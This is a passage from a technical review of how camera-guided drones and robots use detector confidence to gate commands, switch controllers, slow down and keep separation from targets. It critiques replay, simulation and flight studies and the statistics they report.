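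The proof still holds despite this. Suganda and Hu also sorted the calibration errors by estimated region, so the errors for the safest region include cases in which the leader was actually near the edge. But the bound there is allowed to fail in 45% of runs. If these large errors occur in fewer than 45% of calibration runs, they may not affect the margin. A stricter rate would take them into account, but it would also require a larger margin in the region where the robot spends much of its time.

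A drone could reduce the problem by changing regions cautiously. If the estimated direction jumps from 40 to 15 degrees between two frames, faster than the car could have moved, the filter could keep the larger margin until several more frames give a similar estimate. This would not help when the estimate drifts slowly, or when the same error lasts for many frames.

### A position bound for the wrong vehicle

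An error bound describes how far the estimated position may be from the intended target's true position, as long as the tracker makes the same kinds of mistakes as in calibration. Each runway image contained one runway, the landing pad had its own marker, and the robot on the track had a single leader, so none of these tests could reveal a tracker switching between two similar vehicles.

Suppose a drone is 20 metres behind a car, and its tracker switches to a van 30 metres ahead of the car. The van is 50 metres from the drone, and the software may estimate that distance to within 4 metres, so h is positive and the filter permits an approach. As the drone closes to 20 metres behind the van, it passes over the car it was supposed to stay away from. The filter does not intervene, because its barrier now surrounds the van.

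Engineers can protect the separation by giving every detected vehicle its own barrier. In the example, the drone would still be following the wrong target, the van, but it would stay at least 20 metres behind the car instead of flying over it. The filter needs only a box and a reliable distance for each vehicle, not its identity, but a vehicle that the detector misses gets no barrier.

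## Replay and simulation tests of confidence-dependent control

The safety filters described above use an error bound that engineers calculate before the flight. Other controllers monitor a confidence signal during the flight and, when it worsens, withhold a command, hand over to a more cautious controller or slow the drone. Researchers have mostly tested these responses through replay or simulation. In a replay, they feed recorded detections to the control software and compare its commands with the correct ones. In a simulation, the commands move a virtual drone, which changes the images that follow.

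### A command gate on recorded data

The most detailed replay results come from the command gate of Ahmari and colleagues, which helps a drone turn to face a small ground robot. *Visual Heading Prediction for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Ahmari, 2025) introduced the fixed predictor that estimates the robot's direction from the position, area and shape of its bounding box. The gate issues this prediction as a command only if the robot is visible enough, with a box that fills at least 2.56% of the image, and the most recent predictions are stable, with a standard deviation of at most 0.256 degrees.

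In their study of fuzzy-logic steering, Ahmari and colleagues chose both limits on one part of a recording and tested them, unchanged, on another part. They made the recording indoors, where a motion-capture system measured positions to within millimetres. The drone stayed still while a single robot drove around in front of it.

When the gate withholds a prediction, one of two fallbacks supplies the command:

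frozen command = last command

blended command = (1 − α) × last command + α × current prediction

Suppose the last command was 10 degrees, the new prediction is 14 degrees and α is 0.1. Freezing keeps the command at 10 degrees, while blending moves it to 10.4. After a set number of withheld predictions in a row, the system replaces α with a second blending factor. Ahmari and colleagues do not report either factor or how many predictions the stability check covers, so nobody can reproduce their results exactly.

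The tests imitated poor detection by adding random noise to the recorded boxes. One test shifted the centre of the box, with a standard deviation of up to 2% of the image's width and height. Another changed the box's area, with a standard deviation of up to 10%. The table shows the average command error in degrees.

| Added noise | Predictions issued directly | No gate | Gate, frozen command | Gate, blended command |
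|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Box centre, strongest | 1.63% | 0.75 | 3.22 | 0.50 |
| Box area, strongest | 54.0% | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Blending beat freezing in every row, but it beat having no gate at all in only one.

### How a command becomes stale

At the strongest centre noise, the gate passed about one prediction in 61. Between those predictions, the command stayed frozen while the robot drove on. The predictions that passed had an average error of 0.44 degrees, compared with 0.75 degrees for all predictions. The drone would still have received much worse commands, because each one was held for so long that it became stale.

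Smooth commands can hide this failure. Ahmari and colleagues measured how abruptly the command changed from step to step and got 1.81 without a gate and 0.08 with the gate and frozen commands. An engineer who looked only at smoothness and the accuracy of the issued predictions would have chosen the frozen-command version, which had an error of 3.22 degrees.

Freezing also made the commands slightly worse when there was no added noise. The reported averages imply that the withheld predictions had a mean error of about 0.25 degrees, compared with 0.09 for those the gate issued, so the gate withheld the less accurate ones. But a gate improves the command only if the fallback is more accurate than the prediction it replaces, and here the frozen commands were off by about 0.46 degrees and the blended ones by about 0.40. With the strongest area noise, the withheld predictions were off by about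 0.30 degrees, the frozen commands by 0.57 and the blended ones by 0.34.

A simpler gate that checked only the area of the box did 0.3% to 2.3% better than no gate in all three conditions, even with frozen commands. This gate withheld at most 9% of the predictions, so its commands had less time to become stale.

A drone can also stop when its latest detection is stale. *Project SCOUT* (2026) describes a drone that tracks another drone by camera and sets its velocity to zero in this case. After half a second without a valid detection, the software also clears its estimate of the target and starts again. Stopping prevents the drone from flying on in an outdated direction, but a car on an open road soon gets away.

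### Smoothing without a gate

The gate may have contributed little to the best result in the table, the fall from 0.75 to 0.50 degrees. At that noise level, 98.4% of the commands were blends, so the output was close to a running average of all the predictions. The added noise was independent from frame to frame, and averaging removes that kind of noise best. With a blending factor of 0.1, for example, repeated blending would cut the noise's standard deviation to 23% of the original but add some lag.

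Ahmari and colleagues did not test the obvious comparison, a system that always blends and has no gate. At the strongest centre noise, its rule would have differed from theirs in only 1.63% of frames, so its error would probably also have been close to 0.50 degrees. In that case, almost all of the gain would come from an ordinary smoothing filter rather than the confidence checks.

Averaging does not remove errors that repeat from frame to frame, and the stability check does not catch them either. If a hedge hides the left half of a car and every predicted direction is 3 degrees too far to the right, the predictions have a standard deviation close to zero, so the gate issues them. A box that stays on the wrong vehicle also passes the stability check, and if that vehicle is closer than the right one, the box passes the area check more easily too. The replay contained only random noise, which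 a stability check is well suited to detect.

### From the replay to a flight

The commands in the replay did not move a drone, so a frozen command could do more damage in flight than the recording shows. If the command is a correction, such as "turn 5 degrees to the right", the first turn centres the target, but each repetition turns the drone another 5 degrees. After a few repetitions, the target leaves the frame and the detector can no longer find it.

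The stability check could also fail when the detector works perfectly. If it covers five frames at 30 frames per second, a steady change in bearing of 5.4 degrees per second is enough to exceed the limit of 0.256 degrees. If a car 20 metres ahead turns off the road and moves sideways at 5 m/s, its bearing from the drone changes by about 14 degrees per second, so the gate would withhold commands when the drone needed to turn.

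The area limit suits the distances in the laboratory. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, 2.56% is about 7,860 pixels. The sedan in the earlier example fills only about 2,550 pixels at 20 metres and would reach the limit at roughly 11 metres, so the gate would never open at a stand-off distance of 20 metres. Engineers would have to retune both limits for each camera, target type and distance.

### Switching between two controllers

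Fernández Castaño (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification-Based Switching Control Method for Vision-Based Object Tracking*, reports an early closed-loop test in the AirSim simulator. A quadcopter flew towards a blue car with the goal of keeping it centred in the frame at a set size. Five YOLOv5 detectors, each trained on a different part of the image collection, processed every image. The drone steered by the average of their outputs and used the standard deviation of their box coordinates as its uncertainty signal.

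The drone had two H-infinity controllers. H-infinity design minimizes the largest factor by which the system could amplify disturbances, such as wind and measurement noise, into tracking error and control effort. Engineers give each disturbance a weight. A high weight on measurement noise produces a cautious controller that reacts weakly to each new box, and a low weight produces a fast one. Choosing this weight is similar to setting the detector's variance in a Kalman filter.

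Fernández Castaño first tried six noise weights between 0.0625 and 2 in clear weather. The error was smallest at 0.25, although the lowest weight should have given the most accurate flights. At 0.0625, the flights drifted further and further apart, probably because the controller amplified the small detection errors that occur even in clear air. The thesis therefore uses 0.25 for the fast controller and 1.0 for the cautious one.

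The simulator then added dust at settings from 0 to 25%. The fast controller was more accurate in thin dust and the cautious one in thick dust. In the thicker dust, the detectors failed to classify the car correctly and sometimes drew boxes where there was no object.

The switching rule is simple. Every flight starts with the fast controller. Ten times a second, the software smooths the uncertainty signal:

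new smoothed value = 0.9 × old smoothed value + 0.1 × current uncertainty

When the smoothed value exceeds a threshold, the cautious controller takes over until the next take-off. With a threshold of 15, a sudden rise in uncertainty from 7 to 30 triggers the switch after half a second. Fernández Castaño ran 25 flights for each threshold, with random starting positions and dust levels.

| Threshold | Use of fast controller | Terminal error, mean ± standard deviation | Target detected | Average uncertainty |
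|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cautious only) | 0% | 0.301 ± 0.138 | 82% | 5.28 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.366 ± 0.186 | 82% | 5.52 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.301 ± 0.190 | 85% | 7.06 |
| 15 | 74% | 0.220 ± 0.138 | 85% | 7.22 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.407 ± 0.518 | 78% | 7.00 |
| None (fast only) | 100% | 0.394 ± 0.487 | 77% | 6.69 |

The terminal error combines the horizontal, vertical and size errors in the image at the end of the flight, so it is not a distance in metres. With a threshold of 15, this error was 27% lower than with the cautious controller alone and 44% lower than with the fast controller alone.

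### How far the switching result can be trusted

Fernández Castaño compared the flights at threshold 15 with those of each single controller and reported p-values of 0.021 and 0.046, both below the usual limit of 0.05. But Fernández Castaño had chosen 15 as the best of four thresholds using the same 25 flights used in these comparisons. The best of several noisy results usually looks better than it would in new flights. Another 25 flights at the chosen threshold would have avoided this problem.

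The tests were also one-tailed, so they counted only differences in favour of switching. Two-tailed tests double the p-values to about 0.043 for the comparison with the cautious controller and 0.093 for the comparison with the fast one, so only the first remains significant at the 0.05 level. Correcting for the two comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.025, and then neither is significant.

The table shows roughly how much these averages vary by chance. At a threshold of 5, the cautious controller was in use 98% of the time, and the error was 0.366. At a threshold of 0, it was in use all the time, and the error was 0.301. The errors of these two almost identical systems differed by 0.065, which is not much less than the 0.081 by which switching beat the cautious controller. The switching flights also happened to have slightly less dust, averaging 10% compared with 12% and 13%. Flying every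 version from the same starting positions in the same dust would have removed the difference in dust.

The Student's t-test comparing switching with the fast controller assumes that both groups have equal variance, but the variance of the fast controller's errors was about 12 times that of the switching flights. Correcting for this raises the p-value only slightly because the groups are the same size. The shape of the data is a bigger problem. The error cannot be negative, yet the fast controller's standard deviation (0.487) is larger than its mean (0.394), so a few very bad flights must account for much of its average. Switching may help mainly by preventing such flights, and counting them would be more informative than comparing means.

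Even a reliable improvement would not show that the uncertainty signal caused it. A single controller with a noise weight of 0.5, halfway between the two on the list of weights, might do as well. Switching controllers on a timer might also work, because the drone flew towards the car, and a fast start followed by a cautious finish could lower the terminal error regardless of what triggered the change. Fernández Castaño tested the 0.5 controller only in clear weather and did not test a timer.

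### The way a drone flies changes its detector's uncertainty

By far the strongest finding in the thesis is that average detector uncertainty was lower with the cautious controller (5.28) than with the fast one (6.69), although both flew in the same environment with similar amounts of dust. The p-value is below one in a million and remains about that small after allowing for unequal variances.

Fernández Castaño notes that the fast controller accelerates harder, which makes the drone more likely to lose the car from the frame. The detectors found the car 77% of the time with the fast controller and 82% with the cautious one. The measure of disagreement may explain part of the difference in its values between the two controllers. It uses the box's coordinates, so the same relative disagreement gives a higher value for a larger box. A controller that reaches the car sooner spends more of the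 flight close to it, where the box is larger.

Other experiments support the point that camera movement matters. *CA-YOLO* (2026) found that detection scores for a ground vehicle on a fixed route were steadier with a pan-tilt mount switched on than with it off. Steadier scores are easier to use in a confidence gate, though they are not necessarily more accurate. *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026) found that a racing quadrotor's uncertainty about its own position rose just after it passed a racing gate, because it needed time to turn its camera towards the next one. Flying for the benefit of the camera reduces speed. In *UNSEEN* (2026), a planner that ignored perception flew much faster than one that took it into account.

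An uncertainty threshold is therefore specific to the controller as well as the detector. If engineers set it during gentle test flights and then install a more aggressive controller, uncertainty will exceed it more often in the same weather. This dependence can also make a drone switch back and forth between a fast controller and a cautious one. Suppose the threshold is 6. The fast controller produces an uncertainty of 6.69, so the drone changes to the cautious one. Uncertainty falls to 5.28, the drone changes back, and the cycle repeats. Fernández Castaño's one-way switch prevents this, but a single cloud of dust that triggers it leaves the drone on the cautious controller for the rest of the flight. A common compromise is to use separate thresholds for the two directions.

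The flights that switched controllers at a threshold of 15 had the lowest error, but their average uncertainty, 7.22, was higher than with either controller alone. The difference in uncertainty from the fast controller is small enough to be chance. Still, the result is a reason not to use average uncertainty as a substitute for measuring how well the drone flies.

### Passing uncertainty on to the controller

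A switch reduces all the uncertainty in an image to one number. In *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation*, Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza (2022) had tried to pass more of that uncertainty on to the flight command. Their simulated drone had to fly through eight gates arranged in a circle. One neural network compressed each camera image into ten numbers, and a second turned those numbers into velocity commands.

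The full system ran the first network 32 times per image with dropout, which gave 32 slightly different versions of the ten numbers. It passed each version to an ensemble of five control networks, producing 160 predicted commands. When two gates were in view, these commands formed two groups, because the drone could steer towards either gate. The average command pointed between the gates, much as averaging the positions of two possible target cars gives a point on empty road.

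To avoid this, Arnez and colleagues stopped averaging and, for each command, selected the control network whose predictions varied least across the 32 versions it received. The system also issued the lowest forward speed among the predictions. The table shows the average number of gates the drone passed, out of a possible 32, on six tracks with randomly displaced gates. *Quantifying and Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning-based UAV Navigation* (Arnez, 2025) reports that the smaller displacements moved each gate up to 1 metre inwards or outwards and raised it by up to 2 metres. For the larger displacements, these limits were 1.5 and 3 metres.

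| Version | Smaller displacements | Larger displacements |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the image, one control network | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| One version of the image, average of five networks | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| 32 versions with dropout, average of five networks | 19.8 | 9.2 |
| 32 versions with dropout, one network selected, lowest forward speed | 28.9 | 23.1 |

Passing on more uncertainty helped somewhat, but the largest gain came in the last row, which added both network selection and a lower speed. A slower drone has more time to see each gate and correct its course. The simpler versions were not tested at the same low speed, so the separate effects of the two changes are unknown.

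The selection rule also shares a weakness with Ahmari and colleagues' stability check. A control network that ignored the image would give the same command for all 32 versions, so the rule would select it. The rule works only if every network in the ensemble responds sensibly to the image.

### Slowing down as uncertainty rises

A drone can also respond gradually to uncertainty, though the clearest example is a driverless student racing car. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for the car, which drives on a track marked by coloured cones. The classifier sorts the track ahead into seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to either side. When two classes look alike, the network can assign belief to the pair, such as "medium or hard left". It classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9%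 for an ordinary network.

The car measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all seven classes seem equally likely. The software scales the planned speed as follows:

| Entropy | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Stop |

These limits are high. The values imply that entropy is in bits, where the maximum for seven classes is 2.81. An entropy of 2.2 is equivalent to an even split between 4.6 classes, so the car keeps its full speed until the classifier gives almost no information about which way the track goes. The car stops when entropy reaches the equivalent of an even split between about six of the seven classes.

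Some serious mistakes fall in the middle of this scale. When the classifier mistook a hard right turn for an easy left one, the average entropy was 2.31, which reduces speed only to 80%. Entropy averaged 0.61 on correctly recognised straights. A lower first limit would therefore have left most straights at full speed and slowed the car much more before such a mistake, but it would also have slowed the car more often on correctly recognised turns.

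On a normal course, the car kept close to its planned speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed briefly in more complex turns and almost stopped a few times in the tightest or least clear sections. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, it drove slowly for long periods and often nearly stopped. Manchingal and colleagues present these speed records but do not compare runs with and without the slowing rule on lap time or on how often the car left the track. The test shows that uncertainty changed the speed at plausible moments, but it does not measure whether the car became safer.

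After a full stop, a car keeps seeing the same confusing cones, so the entropy may never fall far enough for the car to start again. A hovering drone has a slight advantage because it can climb or turn to get a different view.

### Later tests in closed loop

Few studies directly follow up the switching test. *Expert Switching for Robust AAV Landing* (Tasnim, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) shares an author with the conference paper that Fernández Castaño's thesis builds on, but its system switches between detectors instead of controllers. Like Rasul and Yoon's search planner, the system does not rely on detection scores. A simulated aircraft descends to a helipad while two YOLOv8 detectors run on every image, one trained for small, distant helipads and the other for large, close ones. The software uses whichever detector's box is closer to the centre of the image, then averages the chosen boxes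 over five frames.

The ten test landings started from random positions at heights of 70 to 110 metres. The average touchdown error was 2.5 metres with both detectors, 5.5 metres with the close-range detector alone and 5.6 metres with the long-range one alone. Although the sample is small, the p-value for the comparison with the long-range detector was 0.0019, about the lowest that ten pairs can produce, which means that using both detectors was more accurate in every pair.

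Comparing the combined system with the close-range detector gave a p-value of 0.56. The close-range detector failed to find the helipad in all four landings from 110 metres, and Tasnim and colleagues counted these failures as large errors. Given those errors, the p-value implies that the close-range detector was more accurate than the combined system in each of the other six landings. Switching detectors made the aircraft more reliable from a greater height but somewhat less accurate lower down. Tasnim and colleagues did not compare the combined system with a single detector trained on helipads of all sizes, which most engineers would otherwise use.

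Choosing the box nearest the centre could also reinforce a mistake. In one landing with the long-range detector alone, the aircraft briefly followed a rooftop that looked like a helipad. If the combined system made the same error, it would steer to bring the rooftop towards the centre of the image, and the rule would then favour the rooftop over the real helipad. A drone behind two similar cars could likewise keep following the wrong one, because that car would be nearest the centre.

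*The Constitutional Controller* (2025) estimates doubt about the control system as a whole. In a laboratory, a very small quadcopter flew back and forth between two landing sites while taking coloured areas on the ground into account. A vision model had located these areas, but the researchers fixed the uncertainty of their positions in advance, so the flights did not test a response to changing confidence in detection.

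### Gating, switching and slowing behind a moving car

These methods differ in how quickly they can cause harm. Holding the drone's velocity constant works well only while the car keeps moving as it did before. Suppose a drone follows 20 metres behind a car at 15 m/s, and the detector becomes unreliable for two seconds. If the drone holds its velocity and the car keeps its speed, the distance stays at 20 metres. If the car instead brakes at 5 m/s², the distance shrinks to 10 metres before the drone reacts.

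If the drone slows to 60% of its speed and the car does not brake, the distance grows to 32 metres. This is safer for the people in the car, but the car's box shrinks to 39% of its former area. Smaller boxes tend to make detection less certain, which slows the drone further, until it loses the car. The racing car does not have this problem because the track is stationary. For following, a slowing rule needs a minimum speed, or a time limit after which the drone stops following and searches again.

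Handing over to a cautious controller is a compromise between the two. The drone still responds to new boxes, but more weakly, so it doesn't repeat an old command indefinitely or fall behind on purpose. If the car brakes, however, the weaker response reduces the stand-off distance. Fernández Castaño's drone did not have to follow the car through traffic, so the thesis gives no indication of how much distance would be lost.

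A drone can combine these responses, with some commands depending more on confidence than others. In *HUNT* (2025), a searching drone adjusts its heading towards a possible target even when detection confidence is low, but it starts tracking only when confidence exceeds a threshold. Turning the camera towards a false target does little harm, as the calculation for acting on a detection showed, and the new view may show whether the target is real.

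## Flight tests of target following

*HUNT* tested these weak and strong responses on a real 1.2-kilogram quadrotor, which searched for a target outdoors and then followed it, without GPS and with all computing on board. Real flights expose the detector to wind, vibration, glare and dust at once, which simulators only approximate. They also take far more time than simulated runs, so most studies report only a few.

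### Two thresholds for searching and tracking

While it searches, the drone flies forward at a set speed and height. Weak detections change only its heading, turning it towards the middle of the bounding box. If the target is real, it soon looks larger and becomes easier to detect.

To decide when to start tracking, the software uses the covariance of a Kalman-type filter that estimates the drone's position, velocity and orientation relative to the target. It adds up the variances of these quantities. The sum, called the trace, falls as detections arrive and grows when they stop. Two thresholds control the mode:

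start tracking if trace ≤ lower threshold

return to searching if trace > upper threshold

With a single threshold at 4, a trace that went from 3.9 to 4.2, 3.8 and 4.1 as detections came and went would make the drone change mode at every step. Each change also restarts the filter and the controller, so the drone would keep discarding its latest estimates. With thresholds of 3 and 6, the same readings cause no change of mode. Engineers call this hysteresis. Its drawback is delay, because a drone that has lost its target keeps tracking a predicted position until the trace climbs above 6.

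Like any covariance, the trace also falls when the detector repeatedly draws its box around the wrong object. Because the trace is a sum of variances, it does not show whether the distance or the speed is uncertain.

The drone flew three complete missions. The error column shows how far it strayed from its intended position relative to the target.

| Mission | Target | Set search speed | Mean and top speed | Error while tracking |
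|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban search | Stationary car wreck | 5 m/s | 8.9 and 12.8 m/s | Within 0.5 m |
| Urban pursuit | Mannequin on a moving all-terrain vehicle | 5 m/s | 7.7 and 11.4 m/s | Sideways, within a 1.2 m corridor |
| Forest search | Mannequin | 2 m/s | 6.5 and 9.5 m/s (unreliable GPS) | No figure |

In the urban pursuit, the drone's path bent towards the mannequin before it switched to tracking, so the weak detections steered it as intended. In the urban search, the drone's mean speed was well above the set search speed although the wreck did not move, so it probably accelerated hard once it began tracking. A false detection that brought the trace below the lower threshold could make the drone approach the wrong object just as fast.

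*HUNT* reports no crash or lost target. It also describes no switch from tracking back to searching, so the missions may have tested only the lower threshold. The weakness it acknowledges is that, in search mode, the drone may circle through the same area because it keeps no map or memory of where it has been.

### Separation and missed detections

*NOVA*, an earlier paper from the same group, describes target following in more detail. A similar quadrotor followed an all-terrain vehicle that carried a mannequin or a stop sign as the target. In three tests, the vehicle drove through a maze of shipping containers, along a forest trail, and through a dark metal hangar. In a fourth test, the drone flew 6 metres above the target through both the hangar and the maze.

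| Environment | Drone's top speed | Detection rate | Set distance | Mean distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container maze | 14.0 km/h | 98.6% | 6.0 m | 8.2 m | 6.2 m |
| Forest trail | 53.3 km/h | 94.5% | 8.0 m | 10.0 m | 8.4 m |
| Hangar | 37.6 km/h | 96.2% | 8.0 m | 9.9 m | 8.9 m |
| Hangar and maze, from above | 27.5 km/h | 93.1% | 8.0 m | 9.4 m | 8.8 m |

The drone never came closer than the set distance, though in the maze it had only 0.2 metres to spare. The set distance was only a goal. The controller aimed for a point at that distance from the vehicle and trailed behind that point as the vehicle drove away. Its control barrier functions only had to keep the drone 0.3 metres from obstacles. The distances also appear to be the drone's own estimates, since the paper mentions no separate measurement of the vehicle's position outdoors. Any error in those estimates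 would also be in the table.

When the detector missed the target, the software searched a steadily larger part of the image until the target reappeared, while the filter carried the estimate forward using the inertial sensors. The forest trail was about 1 kilometre long and the drone averaged 35 km/h, so the target went undetected for roughly 5.7 seconds in total. These misses would hardly matter if they were scattered over the flight, but the vehicle would travel about 55 metres if they all fell in a single gap. *NOVA* does not report the longest gap.

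The rest of the time, the software cropped the image closely around the last box, which kept look-alikes out of the detector's input. With this crop, the drone followed the right mannequin among three similar ones in all three trials, and it passed two decoy mannequins near the hangar exit without switching. Without the crop, it sometimes switched to another mannequin in the three-mannequin scene. The crop is least effective after a missed detection, because the software then widens it and may include a decoy while the real target is still out of sight.

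Cropping also let the detector recognise targets beyond about 30 to 40 metres, where the stereo camera could not measure distance reliably. Because the controller had no reliable distance to use, the drone could accelerate rapidly towards a correctly detected target, and its approach was often jerky until the distance readings settled.

The filter could not account for this because its noise settings were fixed. It assumed that the measured horizontal position had a standard deviation of 1 centimetre at every range. The software obtained the distance by sorting the readings inside the box into 15-centimetre bins and choosing the fullest bin. This rounding alone gives a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres.

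The bins did help with occlusion. In one test, a cart carried a pole between the hovering drone and its target. The average of all the distances in the box jumped, while the distance given by the fullest bin stayed close to the true one.

With fixed noise settings, the covariance depends mainly on how recently detections arrived and hardly at all on their quality. *HUNT* does not give its filter's noise settings. If they are also fixed, its mode switch can respond to missing detections but not to poor ones.

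### Search flights that planned over uncertainty

Researchers had tested belief-state planning in outdoor flights several years earlier. In 2021, Sandino, Caccetta and colleagues flew a drone weighing less than 2 kilograms over grassland in Queensland, Australia (*Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data*, 2022). The drone searched a strip of 6 by 60 metres for a mannequin, which lay either in the open or partly hidden by a tree.

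The researchers compared three ways of searching. In the first, the drone flew a fixed back-and-forth survey at 16 metres. In the second, a POMDP planner chose every movement and could descend to 5.25 metres. The third began as a fixed survey, and the planner took over to inspect anything the detector found.

The planner's confidence was the share of recent frames that contained a detection, not the detector's score. It counted the mannequin as found when this share reached 85%. In one flight, the tree hid part of the mannequin from a height of 16 metres, and the share was 19.5%. The planner moved the drone to a viewpoint at 10 metres, where the share rose to 90%.

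The table gives the number of flights in which the drone found the mannequin and the number in which it reported a person somewhere else. A flight could count toward both numbers.

| Search method | Found, in the open | False location, in the open | Found, near the tree | False location, near the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed survey | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Planner throughout | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
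| Survey, then planner | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Flights using the planner found the mannequin more often than the fixed survey near the tree, but less often in the open. Over both locations, the fixed survey succeeded in 8 of 10 flights and the two planner methods in 17 of 24, which is too few flights to show which was better. The combined method was slower, averaging 392 seconds in the open and 289 near the tree, compared with 170 for the fixed survey.

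The false locations came from objects the detector classified as people, such as a parked car. Counting detections does not remove this kind of error, because if the detector mistakes the car for a person in nine frames out of ten, the confidence is 90%. Strong wind caused most of the failures to detect mannequins by shaking the aircraft and distorting the images.

Boiteau, Vanegas and colleagues (2025), at the same university, continued this work indoors in *Model-Based RL Decision-Making for UAVs Operating in GNSS-Denied, Degraded Visibility Conditions*. They made 51 flights with a thermal camera and a planner that represented the target as a bounding box instead of a point. The drone found the target in 49 flights and never hit an obstacle. In the other two, it got stuck moving up and down. It exceeded its maximum height four times because its height sensor had a small offset.

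The target was always in the same place, and the planner had a map of the obstacles. Boiteau and colleagues compared the planner with a fixed route only in simulation, where the planner succeeded in 93% of runs and the fixed route in 50%. On the fixed route, the drone found the target every time at 3 metres above the ground and never at 2 metres, where the camera's view was too narrow. The 50% figure therefore depended on how many runs the researchers simulated at each height.

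They left using the detector's live output to future work. Rasul and Yoon's later planner allows for detection errors but has been flown only in simulation.

### A ladder rail and a confident error

*Borrowed Eyes* (Lorite Mora, Arapis and Faíña, 2026) reports a flight in which a visual estimate was wrong despite having high confidence. The 37-gram drone is too small to carry the sensors it needs to locate itself, so a four-legged robot watches it with a camera mounted on the robot's arm and sends the drone its position by radio. The drone flies a set course and does not follow a target, but a wrong visual estimate reaches its flight controller in much the same way as it would in a drone that does.

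The robot's software outlines the drone in the image and reads the distances inside the outline. The drone is so thin that only 6% to 14% of these readings come from it, and most of the rest come from the background. The software therefore uses the nearest group of readings that is large enough, assuming that nothing is in front of the drone. It then checks that the position has not jumped implausibly and that the drone's apparent size matches its distance. If a check fails, the robot sends no position and the drone relies on its inertial sensors.

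In one test, the drone flew behind a stepladder that stood 0.6 metres from the camera. The software used the distance to a ladder rail as the distance to the drone, and the resulting wrong position passed every check. The drone's filter assigned every position a fixed standard deviation of 5 centimetres, so it gave this one as much weight as a correct one. The drone went 0.68 metres off course before a safety system took over and supplied positions from motion-capture cameras.

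The size check had been too loose because it allowed the apparent width to differ from the expected width by a factor of up to 2.0. For example, the drone might be 1.2 metres from the camera, a typical distance in these flights, while the software places it at the rail, 0.6 metres away. The expected width would then be twice the apparent width, which is just within the limit, so the check would accept the wrong position.

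Lorite Mora and colleagues tightened the limit to 1.5 and repeated the flight. The drone finished its course and stayed within 0.45 metres of it, although the robot could not supply a position for 31.5 of the 65 seconds. Across 30,428 recorded frames, the new limit rejected 43 of 89 false distances and only 0.35% of the valid frames. The other 46 passed. For example, with the drone at 1.2 metres, a rail at 0.9 metres would give a ratio of only 1.33.

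The safety system may not have detected the error. The only trigger the paper describes is 4 seconds without a position, so the system probably took over because the estimates stopped. If so, a steady stream of wrong positions would not have triggered it. The system also had accurate positions from motion capture to fall back on, which a drone following a car outdoors would not have.

Withholding doubtful positions worked well during short interruptions. A person walking between the robots blocked the view for more than half a second 36 times, and the camera found the drone again each time. The longest gap was 2.78 seconds. The drone drifted up to 0.50 metres during these gaps, while its own filter registered only 0.08 metres. The same approach would leave a drone following a moving car with a stale command, because its inertial sensors measure only its own movement.

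### Thresholds, flight counts and comparisons

| Study | How it chose the threshold | Flights | Test of the effect of using uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HUNT* | Gives neither the values nor the method | 3 complete missions, plus searches without a target | None |
| *NOVA* | Has no uncertainty threshold for changing mode | Figures for about 7, including 4 hangar flights | None; tested cropping and distance estimation |
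| Sandino and colleagues | Set it at 85% without explaining why | 34 with a colour camera | Compared the planner with a fixed survey |
| Boiteau and colleagues | Did not use live detector confidence | 51 | Compared the planner with a fixed route in simulation only |
| Lorite Mora and colleagues | Tightened it after a failure and checked it on recorded frames | 1 at each setting behind the ladder | Changed one limit between two flights |

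The ladder flights come closest to isolating the effect of a confidence check, because the obstacle was the same and the researchers report changing only the limit. But there was only one flight at each setting, so a slightly different path could also explain the better result. The count of rejected frames is stronger evidence for the new limit, although it covers all the recorded flights and so doesn't test the limit on new data.

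The comparison by Sandino and colleagues had more flights but changed several things at once. Their planner could descend and choose its own route, while the fixed survey stayed at 16 metres, so even a clear advantage for the planner might have come from flying lower. A simple rule to descend after any detection would have been a better baseline, because it gives the same closer view without calculating uncertainty.

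Researchers could test a mode switch like the one in *HUNT* by alternating flights that use the covariance thresholds with flights that start tracking at the first high-scoring box. If both versions flew the same routes past the same decoys, researchers could compare the number of false approaches to see whether the thresholds helped.

### What 30 flights without a failure can show

Suppose a drone completes 30 flights without a failure. If each flight has the same probability p of failing and the flights are independent, the chance of this result is:

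(1 − p)³⁰

With a failure rate of 10%, the chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty clean flights are therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 10%. A quick way to find this limit is the rule of three. After n flights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

3 / n = 3 / 30 = 10%

The same 30 flights provide much less evidence about rarer failures. A drone that fails once in 20 flights has a 21% chance of completing all 30, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 97% chance. Engineers would need about 3,000 flights without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one of the 30 flights had failed, the upper limit would rise from 10% to about 15%.

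For the 51 collision-free flights by Boiteau and colleagues, the rule gives a limit of about 6%. The rule is less accurate for very few flights, so the exact formula is used for the four hangar flights in *NOVA*, where it gives 53%, and the three missions in *HUNT*, where it gives 63%. Such small sets of flights show that the systems can work but do not rule out frequent failures.

The calculation requires independent trials, so engineers cannot count frames in place of flights. In an earlier camera setup, the checks by Lorite Mora and colleagues let through no wrong positions in 5,539 test frames. Dividing 3 by 5,539 would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the rate of wrong positions, but neighbouring frames are not independent.

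The count must also include failed flights. TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest without GPS* (2026) describes a 44-second video of a Purdue University drone that keeps a person in view between the trees. The laboratory's publications page had no paper on the demonstration when the article appeared, and a video alone does not show how many attempts failed.

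## Experiments with images designed to deceive the tracker

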